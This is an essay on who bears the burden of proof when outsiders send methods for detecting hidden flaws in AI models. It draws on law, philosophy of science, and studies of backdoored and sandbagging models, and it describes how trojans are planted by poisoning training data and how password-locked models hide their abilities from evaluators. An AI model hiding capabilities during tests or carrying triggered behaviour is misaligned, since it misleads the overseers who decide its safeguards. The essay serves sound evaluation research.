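# Unsolicited proposals for testing AI systems: who has to prove what, and how to check them

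## What is being claimed, and what burden of proof means

An unsolicited proposal for testing AI systems is a test or detection method that someone sends, without being asked, to a researcher, laboratory, online forum or public body. The proposer often comes from outside AI research. In a typical letter, the proposer describes a new way of questioning or inspecting AI models, claims that it exposes flaws that the experts' tests miss, and asks the recipient to either use the method or refute it.

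Besides those two options, a recipient can put the letter aside unread, or read it and stay unconvinced without being able to point to a mistake. Whether that is fair to the proposer depends on what the letter claims and how much evidence such a claim needs.

### One flaw, a repeatable test, or a general method

The easiest claim to check is a report of one flaw in one model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems in AI systems, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition is broad and requires neither malice nor actual harm. A prompt that gets a particular chatbot to give instructions its developer forbids would count. To check the report, the recipient needs the steps to reproduce the behaviour, the model and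 version, and the channel through which the proposer reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product). The recipient can then test the prompt without relying on the proposer's word. Ten attempts are better than one because chatbots' responses vary from run to run.

A letter may instead offer a test that anyone can rerun, such as a fixed set of questions with instructions for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers. Two people who run it on the same model should get roughly the same score. If they don't, the instructions probably lack something. Even when they agree, the score may have more than one explanation. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 disguised arithmetic problems wrong. The recipient can confirm the 40 errors in an afternoon, but the errors alone don't show whether the model cannot do the arithmetic or fails only because of the disguise.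 Either claim needs its own evidence.

The most ambitious letters offer a general detection method, a procedure for determining whether any model of some kind has a given flaw. Such a claim covers models that neither party has examined, including some that do not exist yet. Ten striking transcripts from one chatbot may therefore be excellent evidence of a flaw in that chatbot but very weak evidence for the method. Existing channels reflect this difference. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI problems, and the scope they record for each consists of vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents, not methods for finding them.

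### Why hidden flaws are hard to argue about

Detection methods are hardest to check when they are meant to find a hidden flaw, which is a harmful property of a model that ordinary use and standard tests do not reveal. Two examples recur in the research.

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, gives the example of an AI system that screens network traffic for attacks. An attacker who poisons its training data can teach it to ignore any traffic containing the trigger. The system works normally on all other traffic, so testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to suspect anything.

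A model is sandbagging when it hides its true capabilities during a test. Developers use such tests to decide how many safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that underperforms on a test of dangerous skills may reach the public with fewer safeguards than it should have. Clumsy training, or a developer who wants to fool the evaluators, can also make a model underperform without any plan on the model's part.

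Suppose a proposer's method flags a well-known public model as containing a trojan, but the recipient runs the usual tests and finds nothing. The proposer says this is expected because the usual tests miss such flaws. The recipient suspects a false alarm. Both explanations fit everything observed so far, and neither side knows whether the model contains a trojan. Running the method again won't settle the question, because it will probably flag the model again either way.

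Some methods for detecting trojans also produce the trigger, so the recipient can put it into the input and watch the model misbehave. In effect, the proposer has reported one flaw, which the recipient can check like any other. Trigger inversion, a family of techniques that Reese and colleagues describe, works backwards from the model to the trigger. But if a method finds no trojan, the recipient has no trigger to test. Verdicts on sandbagging are hard to check even when they are positive. An investigator can train the suspect model on a correct worked example and see whether its scores jump, but Taylor and colleagues found that this sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too.

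### Making models with a known answer

Researchers get around the problem by planting flaws, which means deliberately training them into a model, so that they know the right verdict before anyone applies a detection method. Taylor and colleagues planted sandbagging by training models to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points better on some task with the password than without it. This requirement ruled out models whose training had simply destroyed the skill. However, a method that finds planted flaws may miss flaws that arise on their own.

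A clean model is a comparison model without the planted flaw. Testers use it to check for false alarms, because a method tested only on flawed models might flag every model. "Clean" means only that the researchers didn't plant the flaw, so the model may still have other problems. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop "natural trojans" from misleading shortcuts in their training data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers could exploit these much like deliberate ones. An alarm on a clean model may therefore occasionally be a real discovery, though the proposer would have to show that separately.

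In a blind trial, the people who apply the method do not know which models are flawed. Without blinding, someone who knows the answers can interpret ambiguous results to fit them, or adjust the method until it gives the right verdicts, and may do either in good faith. After their blind exercise ended, Taylor and colleagues tried further techniques, this time knowing the answers. Several looked promising, but the researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that they would have worked blind.

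Two numbers summarise the outcome of such a trial. The true-positive rate is the share of flawed models that the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. If a trial contains 20 flawed and 20 clean models, and the method flags 18 of the flawed and 6 of the clean, the rates are 90% and 30%. A proposer who reports only successful detections has left out half of the result, because a method that flags every model has true-positive and false-positive rates of 100%.

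Neither rate gives the chance that a particular alarm is correct. That chance also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of flawed models among all the models tested with the method.

### Some evidence and enough evidence

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim with evidence or argument. If whoever has that burden does not meet it, others need not accept the claim. People confuse this with the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to justify a given decision.

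Lawyers divide the burden further, in a way that also suits correspondence about AI. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, by Prakken and Sartor, separates a burden of production, the duty to offer some evidence on an issue, from a burden of persuasion, the duty to prove it to a set standard. In their example, a plaintiff who claims that a contract exists must first produce evidence that he made an offer and that the defendant accepted it. He needs little evidence at this stage, as some courts have asked for no more than a "scintilla of evidence" and others for enough that reasonable people could disagree. If he offers none, he loses without anyone having to weigh the matter. To win, he must then persuade the court that the offer and acceptance are more probable than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must meet the much higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

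Prakken and Sartor's later lecture slides, *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (2018), reduce the distinction to two questions: who loses if nobody provides any evidence, and who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end?

A proposer who asserts in a letter that a method works, but gives neither the procedure nor a result, has not met even the burden of production. One who sets out the procedure and reports its verdicts on a dozen models probably has, but can still fall well short of persuasion if all twelve were flawed and the proposer knew it. In neither case has the recipient shown that the method fails. Prakken and Sartor write that when a party does not meet the burden of persuasion, the fact finder remains unconvinced that the statement is true and "need not be convinced that it is false". The demand to use the method or refute it is therefore mistaken, because "You have not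 shown this" is a complete answer and does not imply that the method is worthless.

They also describe a tactical burden, which is the pressure on whichever side would lose if the argument stopped now. Suppose the recipient finds a counterexample, a real or imagined case in which the method would give the wrong answer. The proposer now has to respond or lose the point. If the proposer repairs the method, the recipient has a reason to look again. This pressure can pass back and forth any number of times, but the burden of persuasion stays where it was. A proposer who says the burden has "shifted" to the recipient is therefore at most describing the tactical burden.

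Courts need a threshold of proof because they have to reach a verdict, but ordinary discussion often doesn't need one. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* that critical discussion often aims only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and that it may not matter whether the belief passes a particular threshold. By that measure, a letter that moves a sceptical reader from "almost certainly wrong" to "probably wrong" has achieved something. The reader needs a standard of proof only when they have to act, and how high it should be depends on the action.

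### Whether to read, to investigate, to rely

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic case for varying the standard in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want higher confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects.

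Rudner considers the objection that a scientist's job is only to state how probable a hypothesis is, and to leave others to decide whether that is probable enough. He replies that stating a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. The reply is ingenious but not obviously decisive. The recipient of a proposal does not have to settle this dispute, because they must choose how to respond to the proposal, even if they choose to ignore it.

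The recipient of a proposal has to decide whether to read it, whether to spend effort investigating it, and whether to rely on the method. Scientists have long investigated ideas without relying on them. Whitt recounts in *Theory Pursuit* that through most of the nineteenth century, many chemists worked on developing Dalton's atomic theory without accepting it. The philosopher Larry Laudan later called these two attitudes pursuit and acceptance, and held that scientists often have good reason to pursue ideas that are plainly less believable than their rivals.

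Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, extends this to experiments. Whether an experiment is worth pursuing depends on how much one might learn, how likely one is to learn it, and what resources the attempt would take. Formal versions of this approach multiply the possible gain by its probability and compare the result with the resources required. Fischer quotes Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while verification consumes time, energy and money.

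The three standards can differ greatly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a working detection method would be worth 5,000 hours of staff time to a laboratory.

- **Reading** the letter takes half an hour. That pays if the chance that the method works is above 1 in 10,000, provided that a reader could recognise a working method on sight. Since a reader often can't, the real threshold is higher, though still low.
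- **Investigating** costs far more. In the final round of their exercise, Taylor and colleagues allowed the team hunting for sandbaggers 240 person-hours for five models, on top of the time that others spent building those models. At 240 hours the chance of success has to be nearly 1 in 20.
- **Relying** on the method exposes the laboratory to a different kind of loss. If a mistaken all-clear does 99 times as much damage as a correct one does good, the laboratory should be more than 99% sure before it acts on one.

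Real recipients will not have such numbers, and Fischer concedes that philosophers' criteria for pursuit give little practical help in choosing between untried ideas. The best experiments to pursue teach something whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson, for instance, they broadly agreed that ruling it out would also advance their field. But when a stranger's detection method fails, the recipient usually learns little except that one more method does not work, so the case for investigating it rests almost entirely on the chance that it succeeds.

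The evidence a laboratory needs before relying on a method also depends on how it will use the method. If an alarm is a reason to look more closely at a model, a false alarm wastes some hours, so the laboratory can tolerate a fairly high false-positive rate. Before treating the absence of an alarm as a reason to release a model, the laboratory needs to know how many flawed models the method misses and whether it would withstand an adaptive attack, which is an attempt to defeat the method by someone who knows how it works.

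## Who has to prove what

Recipients who do not want to refute a letter often reply with a maxim, usually that the burden of proof lies on whoever makes the claim. This gives the right result for an untested detection method, but the usual reason for it is wrong. A recipient who relies on that reason may come to think that only proposers ever have to prove anything.

### The person who asserts

The maxim comes from Roman law. The *Digest*, a collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, preserves the jurist Paulus's rule that the person who asserts something must prove it, not the person who denies it. Philosophers adopted the rule. In a dialogue by George Berkeley, Hylas admits he has no good reason to believe in matter, but says he will keep believing in it until someone gives him a reason to stop. Philonous objects that the proof "should lie on him who has the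 affirmative".

It is often unclear which side is making the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) point out in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* that any positive claim can be reworded as a negative one. "My method catches every trojan" means the same as "no trojan gets past my method". A developer who says that a model has no hidden flaws is making a negative claim, yet it plainly needs support. Pigliucci and Boudry put the burden of proof on whichever side is less plausible given what people already know. For example, someone who denies that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the concentration camps has the burden, because historians have already produced the evidence.

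Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, go further and argue that when people are trying to find out the truth, everyone owes reasons for what they claim, and unequal burdens are the exception. Courts and debating societies assign the burden to one side because they put other aims ahead of truth. A court may throw out reliable evidence, for example, because the police obtained it illegally. In science, a newcomer seems to carry a heavier burden than the defenders of an accepted view, but Dare and Kingsbury think this is mostly an illusion, because the defenders have already done their share of the work and can point to it.

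If they are right, a proposer does not have to provide extra evidence for being an outsider. A famous laboratory with an untested detection method would have to provide the same evidence. A recipient who says the existing tests are good enough should be able to point to results that show it.

Christopher Hitchens gave a blunter rule in *God Is Not Great* (2007): "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." People now call this Hitchens's razor, though a much older Latin proverb has much the same meaning. The rule works well against a letter that contains only a claim. However, "dismissed" can mean either setting the claim aside or declaring it false. A recipient who declares without evidence that the method doesn't work has made an assertion that the proposer can dismiss by the same rule.

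The razor also applies to fewer cases than its users tend to assume. The theologian Randal Rauser has complained that people often use it against positions that have some evidence behind them. The razor does not cover a letter that reports even a few badly chosen trials, so a recipient who rejects such a letter needs some other reason.

### Extraordinary claims

David Hume argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence" and that testimony loses force the more unusual the event it reports. In the 1970s the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The astronomer Carl Sagan changed "proof" to "evidence" and made the slogan famous in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and the television series *Cosmos* (1980).

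The slogan does not define either kind of "extraordinary". Probability theory supplies a definition:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to reach even odds.

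On this reading, extraordinary evidence is evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, whether or not it is spectacular. Ten startling transcripts may fall far short of this standard, because a proposer who tried thousands of prompts would probably have found ten startling answers in any model. A dull table of correct verdicts from a blind trial meets it much better.

It also matters who ran the tests. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. Pigliucci and Boudry write that few people suspected him of fraud, but that the burden of proof stayed with the supporters of parapsychology until others could repeat the results. Attempts to repeat them failed, and Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that subtle errors of method or sloppy controls were the likely cause of Bem's results. A proposer's own trials could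 have similar flaws. If 1 in 20 such trials accidentally reveals the answers, no run of correct verdicts from a single trial can have a likelihood ratio above about 20.

The claims in a typical letter vary in how extraordinary they are. The claim that existing tests miss some hidden flaws is ordinary, since people who plant trojans design them to get past ordinary tests. The claim that a certain procedure catches one kind of trojan in small models is somewhat more surprising. The claim that it catches every hidden flaw in any model is very improbable. Proposers often argue at length for a modest claim and then write as if they had supported the sweeping one.

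The main objection to the rule is that it can protect established opinion. Someone has to set the prior odds. Pigliucci and Boudry concede that objective odds are rarely available, and they reject purely personal ones because a ufologist could then put the burden of proof wherever he liked. They rely instead on agreement among the relevant experts, and they count only people whose expertise other scientists already recognise, so ufologists cannot qualify by calling themselves experts on UFOs. This can become circular when the claim is that the experts' own tests are inadequate, because the experts then decide how likely they are to be wrong. The geologist David Deming has warned that the extraordinary-claims rule can suppress innovation and maintain orthodoxy.

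This arguably happened in medicine. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Dare and Kingsbury recount that in 1983 the organisers of an Australian gastroenterology meeting rejected only eight of 67 submissions, and Marshall's report was one of them. A double-blind trial supported the bacterial theory in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors had placed too heavy a burden of proof on the new theory.

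They also report, in the doctors' defence, that the older treatments healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects, whereas the first antibiotic treatments had unpleasant ones. This is a good reason not to change prescriptions too quickly, but it does little to justify keeping a paper out of a conference, since hearing it would not have required anyone to change treatments.

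Dare and Kingsbury add that consensus is only shorthand for the evidence that led to it. For hidden flaws in AI models, that evidence does not show that existing tests find everything, so a recipient cannot use expert opinion to argue that a gap in those tests is improbable. Experts can legitimately cite how often similar methods have failed, but even a long record of failure does not justify prior odds of zero, which no evidence could shift. Pigliucci and Boudry note that sceptics have had to concede something on acupuncture and rather more on meditation, where the techniques seem to have some effect even if the traditional theories behind them are wrong.

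### "Nobody has refuted me"

Proposers sometimes offer experts' silence as evidence. This is usually an argument from ignorance, in which someone treats the lack of proof against a claim as proof that it is true. Senator Joseph McCarthy argued this way when he accused people of communist sympathies on the grounds that nothing in the files disproved the accusation.

Pigliucci and Boudry argue that such arguments are sometimes reasonable. A biologist who discovers a new species will assume that it uses DNA because nothing suggests otherwise. Her reasoning has the same form as McCarthy's, but it is sensible because of everything she knows about other species. Missing evidence counts against a claim if the evidence would probably have turned up had the claim been true. Gaps in the fossil record are only weak evidence against the theory of evolution, since fossils form only under rare conditions,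 while the lack of any good footage of alien spacecraft is stronger evidence against the claims of ufologists.

The same reasoning applies to missing refutations. If a proposer has written to 50 researchers and none has tried the method, their silence is about equally likely whether or not it works, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the odds hardly change. If three competent teams spent a month trying to break the method and failed, that is evidence that it works, because they would probably have broken a bad one. A proposer who wants credit for being unrefuted should say who tried to refute the method and how they tried.

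Developers can mistake a lack of evidence that a model is unsafe for evidence that it is safe. *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, a teaching text from the CAUL OER Collective, describes a pesticide manufacturer who declares a product safe because his critic has no evidence that it isn't. A developer who says "nobody has found a trojan in our model" makes the same mistake, unless somebody has run tests that would probably have found one.

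Proposers also commonly send many oddities and ask the recipient to explain each one. Pigliucci and Boudry call this "a mug's game" for sceptics, who will never be able to explain them all. Even committed sceptics admit that they cannot identify a small percentage of reported UFOs, as one would expect when investigators have little time and poor records. Suppose a proposer sends 40 strange transcripts and the recipient finds ordinary causes for 37. The other three are evidence of a trojan only if a trojan makes such answers more likely than the usual randomness does. A recipient who explains one transcript should probably say that they are not offering to explain the rest.

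A better exchange starts with the recipient making a prediction: "If your method works, it should flag models with planted trojans. Does it?" The proposer then has to produce that result or explain why nobody should expect it. The proposer might say, for example, that the method detects only flaws that arise naturally. This may be a fair answer, but without an independent reason for the limit, it looks like an excuse invented after the method failed.

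### Judging the claim apart from the person

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of the nationality, religion or class of whoever makes them. He called this norm universalism and paired it with "organized skepticism", the practice of subjecting every claim to critical scrutiny, even widely accepted ones.

Universalism forbids a recipient to conclude that a method is worthless because its inventor is a retired dentist, but it does not require anyone to examine the method. Scientific American's *Is how to engage with the crackpot at the scientific meeting an ethical question?* describes a conference at which "Doctor Crackpot" presents a hopeless theory. The toughest questioner in the room challenges him but gives up after ten minutes of equations. The author writes that Merton's norms in theory give every idea a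 fair hearing, including rigorous criticism, but that in practice scientists choose which ideas to engage with because they have their own work to do. The author thinks this is sensible but worries that people who get used to avoiding cranks may start avoiding colleagues whose strange ideas have some merit.

A recipient cannot always ignore who the proposer is. Pigliucci and Boudry argue that a researcher's background matters wherever others have to take the researcher's word for something, for example that no data were left out. A proposer can largely remove this problem by sending everything needed to rerun the test, so that the recipient has less to take on trust.

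Recipients can also hide a proposer's name from themselves. Many orchestras introduced screens at auditions after the 1970s debate about bias in hiring. Women made up 5% of the players in the top five US orchestras in 1970 and 25% in 1990, and the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse attribute between a quarter and nearly a half of that rise to the screens. A laboratory could similarly remove names and credentials from letters before anyone assesses them. The comparison is imperfect because a proposer's earlier successes or failures may be relevant, whereas everyone agreed that a musician's sex was not.

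The planetary scientist David Stevenson, who also receives unsolicited manuscripts, defends outsiders more warmly in *In defense of Crazy Ideas* (2017). He admires the passion that goes into the manuscripts and says they occasionally merit attention because their authors are free of conventional thinking. Yet he calls them "the most common and least interesting" kind of crazy idea, since most show that the author does not understand how science works. The essay is less help to the typical proposer than its title suggests, because the ideas he mainly defends come from established scientists who move into a neighbouring field, or from leading figures who decide that something is badly wrong in their own. He quotes Richard Feynman's remark that science is "the belief in the ignorance of experts", but takes it to mean ignorance of fields other than one's own.

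Stevenson also argues that a crazy idea can be valuable even if it is false. The astrophysicist Thomas Gold was wrong to think that natural gas was part of the material from which the Earth formed, but he raised a real question about how much carbon lies deep inside the planet. We usually learn less from a failed detection method, but its proposer might still be right about a kind of flaw that nobody had thought to look for. A reader can then look for that flaw without accepting the method.

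### Rejecting an idea without testing it

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists had to reject many ideas untested for science to work. His example was Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Worlds in Collision* (1950) claimed that Venus had passed close to the Earth in historical times and caused catastrophes that ancient peoples recorded. Most astronomers dismissed the book, some without reading it. By the late 1960s Velikovsky was lecturing to large, enthusiastic student audiences. According to the London Review of Books, some philosophers looked for a standard that would show exactly why he was wrong, and others worried that none existed.

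Polanyi argued in *The Growth of Science in Society* (1967) that scientists test only ideas they find plausible. They judge plausibility partly by skills and background knowledge they cannot fully put into words. In Jha's account of Polanyi's view, scientists make these judgements within a shared framework, and even the most original thinker takes parts of it for granted. If scientists had to test every idea they could not formally refute, they would have no time for anything else.

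Scientists long rejected Polanyi's early theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, though later work largely vindicated it. Looking back in 1963, he still called the authority of scientific opinion indispensable, but admitted that its dangers were "an unceasing menace to scientific progress".

His defence is strongest where the shared framework is well established. Velikovsky's planets would have had to break well-tested laws of motion. A letter that contradicts a mathematical theorem can be rejected on similar grounds. But research on hidden flaws in AI models is young, and researchers' sense of what is plausible there is much less tested. A recipient can still decline to test a method that seems hopeless, but "this seems implausible to me" is a weaker reason in this field than in astronomy. Because the judgement is partly tacit, the proposer cannot tell it apart from prejudice.

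The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a more radical view in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He argues that a person can sometimes know that an argument is misleading without being able to find the mistake in it. For example, someone who sees a clever "proof" that 1 = 0 shouldn't start to doubt arithmetic while searching for the error. Fantl extends this to controversial subjects, arguing that if you know a conclusion is false, you know that any argument for it is misleading, and you shouldn't be willing to lower your confidence because of it.

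He adds that a reader who does not understand advanced statistics should expect to find some bad statistical arguments convincing, so that reader's failure to spot an error is weak evidence that the argument is sound. An expert's failure is stronger evidence. A laboratory's press officer can therefore dismiss 60 pages of equations more easily than its leading statistician can, provided that the press officer has good grounds for thinking the conclusion false.

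Most recipients do not have such grounds. They may think a detection method is very unlikely to work, but they don't know that it fails, and Fantl's argument applies only to people who know. He concedes that people who wrongly think they know something can misuse his principle. His argument still supports a more limited point, that readers who can't find an error don't have to accept the conclusion, because failing to find one is only one piece of evidence, and sometimes a weak one.

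### Pursuing an idea and accepting it

Laudan's distinction between pursuing an approach and accepting it eases much of the conflict between Stevenson and Polanyi. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he argued that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it still lags far behind. A detection method that caught two of ten planted trojans last year and five of ten this year, with no more false alarms, may be worth pursuing long before anyone should rely on it.

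Scientists can use Laudan's test to judge what they may reasonably work on, but it doesn't oblige them to work on it. It can be rational for a proposer to spend years on a method and for every recipient to decline to work on it. Sagan drew the same distinction in the passage that made his slogan famous, where he wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued" before asking for extraordinary evidence.

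### What each mistake costs

Philosophers call Rudner's argument about drugs and belt buckles the argument from inductive risk. It holds that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence has to be. Pigliucci and Boudry use the term "prudential" burden of proof for cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. People accept many false alarms from a smoke detector because a missed fire is so much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

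Proposers often appeal to the harm a missed flaw could cause. If a company deploys a network-screening model with a trojan, attackers may get through for months before anyone notices. Proposers argue that people will suffer if they are right and ignored, so others must prove them wrong. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly not believing would be infinite. Pigliucci and Boudry insist that the size of a potential harm never replaces its probability, and warn that a precautionary rule that ignores probabilities can paralyse public policy. Any proposer can describe the same disaster, including two whose methods give opposite results on the same model. The potential harm is a reason to investigate methods that are less likely to work than those one would otherwise consider, but it doesn't make any of them more likely to work.

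Dare and Kingsbury give an example of who bears the burden of proof when safety is at stake. Tim hires a handyman to clean his gutters and offers him a ladder. Tim has to show that the ladder is safe, because the handyman will fall if Tim is wrong, and "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". In general, they put the burden on whoever holds the view that would endanger others if people relied on it and it proved false.

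For AI models, this rule can favour the proposer or count against them. If the proposer's method indicates that a model awaiting release is unsafe, the dangerous view is that the model is safe. But the proposer holds the dangerous view if they want the developer to drop an existing test and release models whenever the new method finds nothing.

A false alarm can waste staff time and delay a useful product. If the proposer publicly claims that a named company's model contains a backdoor, customers may also leave and never hear the correction. McCarthy's victims suffered from accusations they had no practical way to disprove. A proposer therefore needs much better evidence to accuse a company in public than to ask it privately to run a check.

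Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that these consequences of error matter well before the final decision. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour will rarely miss one but will make dioxin look more dangerous. Similarly, anyone who builds a method for detecting trojans must decide how strange an answer has to be before it counts as a sign of one. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more trojans. Proposers should report such choices, because a recipient who faces different consequences from each kind of error might have chosen differently.

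### What the recipient owes

None of these arguments means that an individual researcher has to refute a stranger's method, but she can't claim to have refuted it unless she has. Truzzi distinguished doubt from denial, and thought that people who deny a claim while calling themselves sceptics gain an unfair advantage. On his account, a sceptic who says that a claim is unproved has nothing to prove, but a critic who says that the result came from a faulty experiment has made a claim and has to support it.

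Pigliucci and Boudry borrow an image from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who compared a person without the burden of proof to soldiers in a strong fort. The soldiers are safe inside but may lose everything if they march out to fight in the open. Recipients of a proposal stay in the fort if they say only "I am not convinced." If they say "This cannot work, because language models have no memory," they leave it by making a claim they have to defend. A proposer who knows of a model with memory will then win the argument, even if the proposed method is useless.

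A recipient who tries the method and sees it fail should also be careful not to conclude too much. Laudan argued in 1965 that anyone who claims to have falsified a hypothesis must prove that no change in the background assumptions could rescue it. Pigliucci and Boudry accept the logic but point out that some such change is nearly always possible, so the standard must be looser in practice. The recipient can report what happened: "Your method missed the planted trojan in this model, with the settings you gave." That is easy to support, whereas "Your method does not work" is a much broader claim.

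Recipients who have made public claims have further duties. Fantl discusses the logician Ralph Johnson's rule that anyone who argues for a conclusion must answer serious objections to it. Johnson criticised the philosopher John Searle for answering a critic with only a footnote saying that the critic's conclusion "seems unwarranted". The rule probably applies to a researcher who has published a claim that her test detects every trojan, though not to one who has merely received a letter. If a letter then describes a trojan that her test misses, she should reply. Fantl rejects a general duty to engage, but his case rests on people who know that the objection is misleading, and she may not know that.

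If every individual may decline to read a proposal, however, a sound method could go unread by everyone. Fantl sets out an argument that a person whom everybody ignores has been wronged, and that this might create a duty for the group even if no single member has one. He does not accept the argument as a general rule, but it has some force when nobody yet knows whether the person is right. A public body responsible for AI safety is an obvious candidate to carry out such a duty on everyone's behalf. It would plausibly need to offer an open way to submit a method, apply the same criteria to everyone, and say honestly whether anyone has examined the method, but it would not need to refute every letter.

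Developers arguably owe more, for reasons Dare and Kingsbury illustrate with two everyday cases. Taxpayers have to prove their income because they hold the records. Buyers of used cars usually have to check for faults themselves, because the seller knows more but has a motive to keep quiet. A developer resembles both the taxpayer and the seller, because it holds the model, the training data and the internal test results, and it loses money if anyone finds a serious flaw. This suggests that the developer should produce the relevant facts and that outsiders should also be able to inspect the model for themselves.

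The developer should also be able to support its own claims about its model, such as a claim that the model is safe, and it should check any specific reported problem that others can reproduce. It cannot fairly demand proof from a proposer while withholding the only materials needed to produce that proof. But a developer's refusal to give access does not show that the proposer's method works, and the proposer still has to prove the method on another model.

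## Deciding whether to read a proposal

A researcher who gets one unsolicited proposal a year can read it, but one who gets ten a week has to turn most of them away before knowing which are good. Any quick way of doing this will lose some sound proposals, so the researcher has to decide how many they are willing to lose for each hour saved.

### Why claims cost less than checks

Anyone can claim in one sentence that a method finds every trojan, but checking the claim requires obtaining models with and without planted trojans and running the method on them. Programmers call this imbalance Brandolini's law, after Alberto Brandolini, who joked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Nobody has measured the ratio, but a factor of ten seems low for detection methods.

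Writing a plausible proposal used to take some effort. The proposer had to learn the vocabulary and read a few papers, which limited the number of proposals and showed that the writer was at least serious. A language model can now write 60 pages in minutes, with equations and references. It can also help check proposals, but someone still has to supply the models and take responsibility for the result.

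Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has described how long it takes to check reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that each report occupies three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Some members have only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report can take all the time they have that week.

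### Refusing a whole class of claims

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining claimed perpetual motion machines and solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. More than a hundred false solutions from the period survive in the scientific literature and the Academy's minutes.

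The historian Marie Jacob's *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (2005) identifies two reasons for the Academy's ban on circle-squaring. One was a myth that solving the problem would win a prize. The other was that experience had convinced members that criticising the solutions was useless. The Academy was spending time on reports that neither uncovered a discovery nor stopped the letters.

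Nobody had yet proved that trisecting an angle, doubling a cube and squaring a circle were impossible with compass and straightedge. Pierre Wantzel proved it for the first two in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann for the third in 1882. The Academy relied on the fact that every earlier attempt had failed, and it turned out to be right.

The ban on circle-squaring manuscripts was also easy to apply, because a clerk could recognise one from its title. Detection methods for AI models are harder to sort by title. If a laboratory refused every method that claims to find all flaws in all models, proposers would soon learn to word their claims more narrowly. Refusing all methods for detecting trojans would be foolish, since some do catch planted trojans.

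### Open sessions, journals and checklists

The American Physical Society has taken almost the opposite approach at its meetings. It has long let members give short talks without peer review, and organisers tend to put the strangest ones in the same session. The speakers get a hearing, though perhaps only from each other, and nobody has to decide who is right. The society has to provide a room and some time.

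When an outsider submits a paper to a journal, an editor rejects it if it is hopeless and otherwise sends it to specialists, who are supposed to apply the same criteria to everyone. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published a test of this system. They had resubmitted 12 papers by authors at prestigious American departments, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had already published them. Editors or referees recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws of method. The study was small, and it had no comparison group of papers under famous names, so it can't show whether the referees were prejudiced against unknown authors or just inconsistent. In either case, a rejection by referees is weaker evidence against a paper than it looks.

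Individual recipients often use a list of warning signs. The mathematician John Baez wrote his half-serious Crackpot Index in the 1990s for people who receive revolutionary theories of physics. The proposer starts with minus 5 points and gets 5 for each word in capitals, 10 for offering a prize to anyone who finds a flaw, 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo, and 50 for claiming a revolution without making any testable prediction.

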